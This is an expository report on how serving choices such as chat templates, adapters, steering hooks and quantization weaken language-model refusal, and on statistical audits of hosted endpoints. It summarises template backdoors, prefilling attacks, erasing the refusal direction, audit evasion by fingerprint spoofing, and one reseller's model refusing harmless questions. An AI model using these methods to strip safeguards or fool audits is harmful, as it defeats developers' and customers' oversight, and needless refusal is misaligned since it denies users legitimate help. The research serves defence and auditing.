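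Chat templates normally only handle formatting, but safety training uses a particular format and may not carry over to another. *ChatBug* (2024) showed that a mismatched format can weaken refusal. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), a trivial change to the template defeated refusal in six of eight open models with about 7 billion parameters. Only five of the eight came with a template configuration on their download pages, so a careless host could easily get the format wrong. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes.

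A template is also a small program that can behave differently for different requests. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 models so that the models misbehaved only when a request contained a chosen phrase. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present, and they measured no change when it was absent. The experiment shows that a template can greatly change a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same, though it did not measure refusal.

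A GGUF file stores the chat template alongside the weights, so comparing the file's hash with that of a trusted original would reveal an altered template. Often there is no trusted original, because developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the GGUF builds. Automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for open models, did not flag the altered templates.

Hosts adjust sampling settings to make replies more varied or more predictable. Raising the temperature makes refusals less consistent, as described earlier, but it does not seem to make models more compliant overall. In *The Instability of Safety*, models complied least often (3.0% of the time) at the highest temperature, possibly because their answers were less coherent.

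### The first few tokens of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) helped explain why refusal is so easy to disturb. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The researchers then took the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, and started its replies with a stock refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

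When a reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, since people rarely write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. A model that reliably opens with a refusal also gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening.

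This matters for hosts because the engine's operator can write the start of a reply, which some services offer as a feature for controlling style or format. The operator can also search for sampling settings that avoid the usual refusal. Attacks using such a search succeeded 54.9% of the time on the same model.

Safety training can affect more than the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. Attacks that supplied five tokens then succeeded 2.8% of the time, and the search over sampling settings succeeded 11.3% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from introducing safety examples in stages. In three models, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, including in text well past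 the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm can still be detected from models' internal values deep into a harmful reply, and it uses that signal for a defence that the host would have to apply at run time.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the engine combines with the model's own. Companies use adapters to specialise a model in a field such as medicine or law without storing another full copy. The original weight file and its hash stay the same.

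Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained adapters for eight professional fields on seven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time when the training data covered only the field, and 1.4% when it also included safety examples. The underlying models were pretrained but had no refusal training, so the result shows that an adapter can determine whether the combined model refuses, but not how much an adapter weakens refusal in a model already trained to refuse.

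Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on that question. They trained the full weights, but an adapter can be trained in the same way. Training on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma-7B's rate barely changed, from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Hosts can repair some of these adapters. Arazzi and colleagues built a program that converts an unsafe adapter into a safer one without the original training data. It cut average attack success from 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the specialist knowledge. *CSULoRA* (2026) also reports a large reduction from correcting finished adapters. But a host first has to notice the problem, and many may not run even basic checks. Only 6 of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed the checks in *Audit Before You Merge* (2026). Most of the failures occurred because the adapter belonged to a different model from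 the one the auditors had specified.

### Hooks and the refusal direction

Researchers attach hooks to study how a model works, and a host can use them to monitor it for signs of misuse. Hooks can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern of changes, called a direction, to the thousands of numbers that make up its internal state. People have used steering to make models more truthful or less prone to flattery.

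Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared internal values on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in these values that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

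Arditi and colleagues also showed that a particular edit to the weights is mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction while the model runs. One host could therefore edit the weights and another could use a hook to get identical behaviour, but a hash check would detect only the edited weights. Signed releases of the inference engine would make a hook harder to add undetected, though an operator may still be able to change the program after it starts.

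On a standard test of 159 harmful requests, attacks on the edited Qwen models succeeded 78% to 84% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% for direct requests to the original models. The host also controls the system prompt. For Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with the default prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 research that found that many directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. These findings help explain how models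 work, but hosts retain most of their power over refusal.

A host can also weaken refusal by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, though without a jailbreak the change was usually under 15 points. In five of the six models, the steering's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in attack success under one type of jailbreak. *Steering Externalities* (2026) also found that steering for harmless purposes weakens refusal, partly by changing the first few tokens of the reply.

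Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, showed that most of this damage is avoidable. They found and removed the part of each steering direction that weakened safety, while keeping the intended effect close to the original.

| Average attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
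| Steering without its overlap with the known refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Steering after Li and Kasneci's correction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing only the overlap with the known refusal direction helped much less, which supports the view that refusal involves more than one direction.

### Random noise

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added random noise to the internal values of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than pushing them in a chosen direction as steering does. At the strongest noise level, one AI judge rated 62.7% of replies to harmful requests as unsafe, up from 8.3% without noise. The rise was much smaller under a second judge, from 10.7% to 23.3%. The model's accuracy on general tasks also fell from 67.8% to 51.8%, so some of the "unsafe" replies may have been too garbled to help anyone.

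By contrast, the random weight changes that Kaya tested had almost no effect on refusal on average. Moderate noise therefore looks like a much smaller threat than a hook aimed at refusal.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the model more resistant. At a lower noise level, the first judge's figure was 37.3% for the original model. Additional safety training of the usual kind accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the figure to 26.0%. A short final stage that tested the model under random changes to its weights reduced it further to 23.7% and added only about 13% to the training time.

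### Whether trained safeguards can bind an unwilling host

If whoever runs the engine can remove trained safeguards, guarantees based on the weights hold only when the host chooses to keep those safeguards. The evidence supports this argument for refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal without further training or examples of harmful answers, and with little effect on the models' other abilities. Kaya also assumes that someone who holds the weights locally can remove safety training directly.

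So far, the evidence that tamper-resistant training makes a model's behaviour harder to change at run time comes mainly from weaker attacks. The deeper safety training by Qi and colleagues worked well against attacks that supplied the opening of the model's response or used unusual sampling settings, but the model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples, although those attacks succeeded less often in several cases. Liu and colleagues tested against random noise, which is much easier to withstand than a hook that erases refusal.

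Qi and colleagues had more success with a fine-tuning method that limits how much training can change the first few tokens of a response. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. But the method protects a model only if whoever trains it chooses to use the method. It would suit a developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, but a host could avoid it by using ordinary training software.

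Some safeguards, such as filters, run outside the model. In the main RefusalBench test, 99.8% of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals had the same recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues think this fits a small set of stock refusals better than case-by-case reasoning. They attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than to the weights alone, though they could not separate the effects of the two. If they are right, a customer who rewrites the system prompt leaves part of the protection in place. A host that runs the filters can switch them off, so filters constrain an unwilling host only if another party runs them and every request must pass through that party.

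The argument is too favourable to willing hosts, who can unintentionally weaken refusal through a mismatched template, a specialist adapter or well-meant steering. It is also too broad if "weight-level guarantees" includes limits on what a model knows, because removing refusal does not supply knowledge the model never learned. A developer that filters dangerous material out of the training data, or tests a deliberately dangerous version as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is relying on those limits, which a host cannot change through control of the engine alone. To get round them, a host would need suitable data and the skill to train the model further, or another source for the missing knowledge.

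## Audits of what hosted endpoints actually serve

A customer of a hosted model sees only its replies. The host may have substituted a cheaper model, rounded the weights, added a hidden system prompt or loaded the wrong chat template, and each reply can still look plausible. A single reply is weak evidence either way, so auditors collect many replies from an endpoint (the address at which a host offers a particular model) and compare them as a group with replies from a copy they trust.

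### The comparison as a statistical test

For each prompt x, a model gives every possible reply y some probability. Call these probabilities P(y | x) for the trusted reference and Q(y | x) for the endpoint. An audit starts from the null hypothesis that the two are the same,

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x in the test,

and looks for evidence against it. The auditor never sees the probabilities themselves, only samples of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, estimate the gap between the two from those samples with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

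MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are two reference replies to the same prompt, q and q′ are two endpoint replies, E is the average over all such pairs, and k scores how similar two replies are. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its replies should resemble the reference's about as much as the reference's resemble each other, so the result will be close to zero. Gao and colleagues tried several scores, and the most effective with small samples counts the positions where two replies have the same token. Checking whether whole replies match works badly because two long replies are almost never identical.

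Suppose the prompt calls for a colour and an animal. The reference returns "red fox" three times and "red cat" once. The endpoint returns "blue fox" twice and "blue cat" twice.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Matching positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reference replies | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| Two endpoint replies | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| One of each | 16 | 8 | 0.50 |

The MMD is 1.50 + 1.33 − 2 × 0.50 = 1.83. To test whether chance could produce a gap that large, the auditor runs a permutation test. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which replies came from the endpoint, so the auditor can randomly split all eight into two new groups of four and recalculate the MMD. There are 70 possible splits. Only two, the original and the same split with the groups swapped, give 1.83 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false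 alarm would reject the null hypothesis. Real audits have far too many replies to try every split, so they use many random ones.

### Llama endpoints in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They had five models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and then did the same with versions they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). The test's median power, the rate at which it detects a real change, was 77.4%. It also detected further training quite well, and it caught every swap between unrelated models. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect, with power of around 75%.

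A summer 2024 audit covered 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Some of the differences were large. By the audit's measure, replies from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They were also less varied than the originals, and either changed weights or a changed sampling setting could explain this.

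At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect replies. Fireworks said it reused stored answers to similar requests. Together said it quantized models, but it still passed every test. Liang is a co-founder of Together, but the researchers did not share the results with any host before publication. The findings are now more than two years old, so they are little evidence of what these companies serve today.

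### Quantized copies and mixed traffic

Earlier experiments tied quantization to unpredictable shifts in refusal, and it is one of the hardest changes to detect from outside. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the replies of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, with 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time in earlier research.

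Benchmarks were little better at detecting substituted models. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%, a gap too small for most auditors to measure reliably on their budgets. Asking a model what it was revealed at most its family name, and a system prompt could often make it claim another identity. Exact matching would flag honest hosts as well as dishonest ones. Even with random sampling switched off, replies from commercial hosts never exactly matched those that Cai and colleagues generated locally in 100 queries.

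The MMD test's power against 8-bit copies stayed below 20% on smaller models. Gao and colleagues had found it strong against 8-bit versions, and the reason for the conflict is unclear. The test worked better on larger models, but when Cai and colleagues mixed the traffic so that only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest host. A host that uses the quantized copy for only part of its traffic therefore saves less but is much harder to catch.

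Some hosts return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose. These are far more revealing than text, because rounding the weights changes the probabilities even when the words stay the same. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, but they still varied with the inference engine and the type of GPU when the weights were identical. The auditor also needs a copy of the reference weights, which rules out closed models. In March 2025, seven of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned at least some log probabilities, while Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, Mistral and Nebius returned none. Any host can withdraw the feature.

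### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked to choose at random, models tend to favour particular answers, which differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. A collection of such preferences works as a fingerprint for a model, and gathering it requires little output because each answer is a single word.

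Bruckner put ten questions of this kind, in four languages, to 165 models through OpenRouter. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. Bruckner compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical answer patterns and 1 for patterns with no answers in common. The median divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

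An auditor has to choose the distance above which to reject the host's claim. With a lower threshold, the auditor wrongly flags more honest hosts but misses fewer substitutes. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, 9.5% with 16 combinations (240 queries), and 10.6% with eight (about 120 queries). The 240-query audit cost a few cents or less.

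An error rate of 7.3% is good for the price but a poor basis for an accusation. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints served a substituted model, the test would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 66 of the 900 genuine ones, so roughly four accusations in ten would be wrong. Results in practice would probably be worse, because Bruckner's figure comes from comparing a model with itself on the same mix of hosts. When the reference came from a different host, the chance that a genuine pair looked closer than a false one fell from 97% to 88%.

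Bruckner's survey had enough data to compare two hosts of the same model in 34 cases. In ten of these, the hosts' answers differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The largest gap, 0.72, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of a small Llama model. GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.39 apart, although Microsoft seems unlikely to be substituting a cheaper model. Bruckner lists updated weights, approved quantization and caching as innocent explanations for such gaps. Unexpectedly, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. The resemblance is strong but does not prove which model Writer runs.

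Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned the same idea into a formal test with more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, pⱼ, and a formula called the Cauchy combination merges them:

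T = average of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The formula lets one informative question outweigh several useless ones. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005, whereas a simple average would be 0.4. This helps detect a host that recognises some of the questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

For the four models that Miao and colleagues studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the host used one of 15 other models to serve all its traffic. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Miao and colleagues can also estimate what share of requests a substitute handles. In simulations where the substitute handled half the requests, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and under 2 points with 2,500. The estimate assumes that the host substitutes at the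 same rate for every prompt, which would not hold if the host recognised audits.

The test's weakness is that it often fails a model when only the configuration has changed. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but asked for direct answers or a particular output format, for instance, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. These failures are false alarms if the test is meant to check only the model's identity. But the system-prompt experiments described earlier show that a host can alter refusal rates without changing the weights, so someone who relies on a developer's safety results might well want to know about an undisclosed prompt.

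### Resellers and routers

Routers such as OpenRouter disclose which hosts they use, but many resellers do not, so buyers cannot tell where their requests go. These resellers sell access to closed models under their own accounts, often at a discount or to customers in countries that the developer does not serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and identifies 17 that were used for experiments in 187 academic papers. Fifteen had operators with no verifiable identity, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared.

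Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited eight models at each of three resellers. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a set of diagnostic questions and finds the closest match among known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) matched the wrong model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and two resellers' versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its cheaper non-reasoning one. In a trial on six endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time.

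Some of the 11 mismatches do not look like fraud. Four pointed to a newer or more capable model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Such a swap is unlikely to save the reseller money, although one reseller charged about seven times the official price for one of these. At two resellers, the tool matched endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep pace on standard tests, but it seems more likely that the endpoints were running some other model and the tool picked the nearest one in its collection.

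Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google directly. Checking only the model's identity would have missed this gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning budget to save money.

*Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint*, or *KBF* (2026), uses facts at the edge of what a model knows, where the model reliably gets some answers right and makes characteristic mistakes on others. In a controlled test, the method caught all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 endpoints serving the advertised model. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, mostly those selling expensive closed models.

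Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, built on that method to audit 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose 25 questions per model that the official version answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheap resellers differed from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues had found no link between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy. At the two worst resellers, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered about 41% of the questions correctly, compared with at least 99% for the official service.

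Wu and colleagues repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 reseller-model pairs they could retest, nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two failed only the second. One reseller that had passed with GPT-6 Astra now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This could mean that the reseller was sending part of its traffic to an older model. Whatever the cause, a certificate based on the first audit alone would have been out of date within three weeks.

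The resellers' usage reports were also suspicious. For a question that OpenAI counted as 36 input tokens, three resellers reported about 4,400. The extra tokens could be a long hidden system prompt or padding on the bill. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of these three resellers, and there the customer paid for the extra tokens. Four resellers returned requests to use a tool even though the customer had disabled tools, but none did so in the second round. The researchers looked for malicious additions in 3,332 replies about code and software setup and confirmed none. However, an attacker would be more likely to wait for passwords or long sessions, which the researchers' requests did not involve.

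The accuracy test often misses substitutions between closely related models. When Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra traffic to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when half the traffic was sent to Luna. Cheaper models from other developers were much easier to detect.

| Audit | What the auditors compared | Failed |
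|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | Hosts' Llama endpoints with Meta's weights | 11 of 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | Resellers' endpoints with known fingerprints | 11 of 24 |
| *KBF*, 2026 | Endpoints on six platforms with official services | 7 of 28 |
| Bruckner, July 2026 | Pairs of hosts offering the same model | 10 of 34 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026, first round | Resellers' endpoints with official services | 14 of 36 |

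The audits found failure rates between 25% and 46%, which shows that measurable differences are common. These rates are not estimates of how common substitution is, because none of the auditors sampled the market at random and each used a different test.

All these methods work best against a host that isn't trying to evade them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a technique called GhostPrint, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Some hosts may also recognise audit questions. Bruckner suggests continually rewording them, since there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, but has not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. Proofs supplied by the host's own hardware avoid these problems but require the host's cooperation.

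### Tests that developers publish for hosts

Developers of open models have reason to care about hosts because customers tend to blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released a test after finding that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company said it wanted customers to be able to choose a host on performance as well as price and speed.

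The test focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model outputs to have other software search, run code or look something up. In EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which adapts the test for a general evaluation program, the tester replays a fixed set of conversations on a host's service and compares the results with stored results from Moonshot's own service. The tester measures how often the two sets of results match on whether a tool is called, and the share of calls whose arguments follow the required format.

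Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results for Kimi K2 Thinking, dated November 15, 2025, list 1,958 tool calls from the company's main service and 1,703 from the host Fireworks, all correctly formatted. Moonshot gives the agreement between its main service and its own faster version on when to call a tool only as 73% or more. Even two services from the same developer therefore disagree fairly often, and an outside host can't reasonably be held to a higher standard.

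Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks:

| Check | What it can expose | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sampling settings that the host ignores or fails to enforce | All tests must pass |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
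| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and quantization damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Wrong decisions to call a tool, or malformed calls | Compared with Moonshot's own service |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks | Not published with the other scores |

The verifier includes long mathematics answers because short benchmarks can miss errors that build up over thousands of tokens. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and has said it will keep a public leaderboard of their results. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K2.5, cites the verifier in its documentation.

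OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss. It publishes a compatibility test that checks, among other things, whether a host has set up the tool-calling template correctly, and an evaluation suite that asks the 30 AIME questions eight times each. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that different hosts of gpt-oss-120b got different scores on AIME 2025 when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them, and that the firm updated its results that August after several hosts made fixes. Willison ran OpenAI's evaluation suite on a laptop against the smaller gpt-oss-20b in about three and a half hours.

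These tests are better at catching honest but careless hosts than dishonest ones, because the questions are public and a dishonest host could give them special treatment. They also don't cover closed models, for which the developer's own service is usually the only reference.

### What a detected difference can mean

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that two sets of replies differ, but not why, and most of the causes researchers have confirmed are mistakes. When customers complained about poor scores from Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong sampling settings. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer tried to match Moonshot's results with the published weights and found that tool calling was broken from the start, although nobody involved had any reason to cheat. The hosts of gpt-oss that improved their scores after the first benchmarks presumably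 had similar faults.

Quantization is harder to classify because it counts as a substitution only if the host hasn't disclosed it. If the host has, as Together did in 2024, customers are getting what the host advertised, even if the developer never tested that build. A statistical test gives the same result in both cases, so the auditor also has to read the host's documentation.

Numerical variation is the most benign cause. Different GPUs and engines add numbers in different orders, and the resulting tiny differences can change one token and then the rest of the reply. Gao and colleagues allowed for part of this by accepting either of two number formats as genuine. An auditor can also measure the normal variation by testing two copies known to be genuine against each other. Wu and colleagues did not run a dedicated test of this kind alongside their repeat audit, so they can't say how many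 verdicts changed between rounds because the reseller changed something.

An accusation of fraud needs several pieces of evidence that point the same way. The case against a reseller would be fairly strong if its replies matched a specific cheaper model on more than one kind of test, the mismatch with the advertised model persisted after the auditor had ruled out prompts and settings as the cause, and the reseller charged for the expensive model. Wu and colleagues do not accuse anyone, partly because instructions alone can change scores substantially. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing.

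### Whether audits measure safety

Only one of the audits of live endpoints described here, by Zhang and colleagues, set out to measure safety. They took harmful requests from two standard collections, disguised them with four known jailbreaks, and sent them to three models at each reseller. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1.

In the largest differences, the resellers' endpoints were less harmful than the official ones. Under one jailbreak, which scrambles the text of the request, Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. These same reseller endpoints did badly on medical questions, so they may have been less able to unscramble the request rather than more willing to refuse it. In the other direction, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and OpenAI's scored 0.02. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is double, but both scores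 are close to zero. Researchers who test through a reseller may publish a jailbreak's success rate against a named model when they have measured only the reseller's configuration of it.

Wu and colleagues found by accident that one reseller's Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions in the second round, while the official service refused one. The reseller's accuracy looked normal once they excluded the refusals, so its version seems to have differed mainly in how readily it refused.

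Other audits exclude refusals by design. Bruckner leaves them out of the fingerprint so that changes to a model's safety layer won't disturb the identification. This is sensible for working out which model is running, but a host could weaken the model's refusals and still match the fingerprint perfectly. Moonshot's six checks don't include refusals either.

An auditor could run a simple, direct test by sending the same harmful requests to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, then comparing the refusal rates. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would require roughly 700 requests to each, which is more than Miao and colleagues need to identify a model but still affordable. However, the host might not tolerate the test. One of the resellers that Wu and colleagues audited disabled three of their access keys after safety refusals, even though they had been asking only harmless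 questions.

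## Cases where a serving change altered a model's behaviour

Unlike an outside auditor, a host can examine its own code and logs to find out why a model's replies have changed, and several companies have published accounts of faults they found that way. Most were serving their own models and could compare against the original weights, the source code and their own test results, but they still often needed weeks to find the cause.

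### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimised code, but Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it traced the complaints to three separate bugs.

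| Fault | Models | Began | Ended on Anthropic's own service | Cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix started September 4, complete September 16 | Complete September 16 on Google's Vertex AI, September 18 on Amazon Bedrock |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 | Unaffected |
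| Compiler error in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | Unaffected |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let Sonnet 4 read a million tokens at once. Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had whole conversations with a badly configured model while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to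 the wrong kind of server. On Bedrock, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. On Vertex AI, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

Anthropic's public notices overstated the progress of its repairs. On September 9, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the routing fault and the compiler error as resolved. Three days later, it added that the compiler error also affected Opus 3. According to the postmortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until September 16.

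The second fault came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who asked in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. It also caused obvious syntax errors in code.

Neither this fault nor the compiler error reached Bedrock or Vertex AI, so for about a week in late August, Sonnet 4 probably worked better on Amazon's service than on Anthropic's own. The audits of closed models treat the developer's service as the reference. An auditor who compared the two services that week might have found a real difference and wrongly blamed Amazon.

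### How the most likely token disappeared

The compiler error took the longest to explain. Before picking each token of Claude's reply, the engine uses top-p sampling to avoid nonsense: it keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and discards the rest. To do this it must rank the tokens, which is slow on TPUs because the probabilities are spread over many chips. Anthropic therefore used a faster method, approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

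The engine sometimes dropped the most likely token. Suppose the next word after "The capital of France is" has a 95% chance of being "Paris" and a 2% chance of being "a". If the engine drops "Paris", the remaining options share all the probability, and the chance of "a" rises to 40%.

Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024. Its model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps could then give different results for which token was the most likely. As a simplified example, one step might compute the highest probability as 0.4010, and a later step might keep only tokens with at least that probability. If the later step used 16-bit numbers, it would round the best token's probability to 0.4004 and discard it. Anthropic added a workaround.

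In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k. That bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient, and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision. It warned that this fix could slightly change which tokens near the threshold were kept.

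### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check the results, and tries the change on a small group of users. None of these checks caught the faults. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a stray token may not change the final score.

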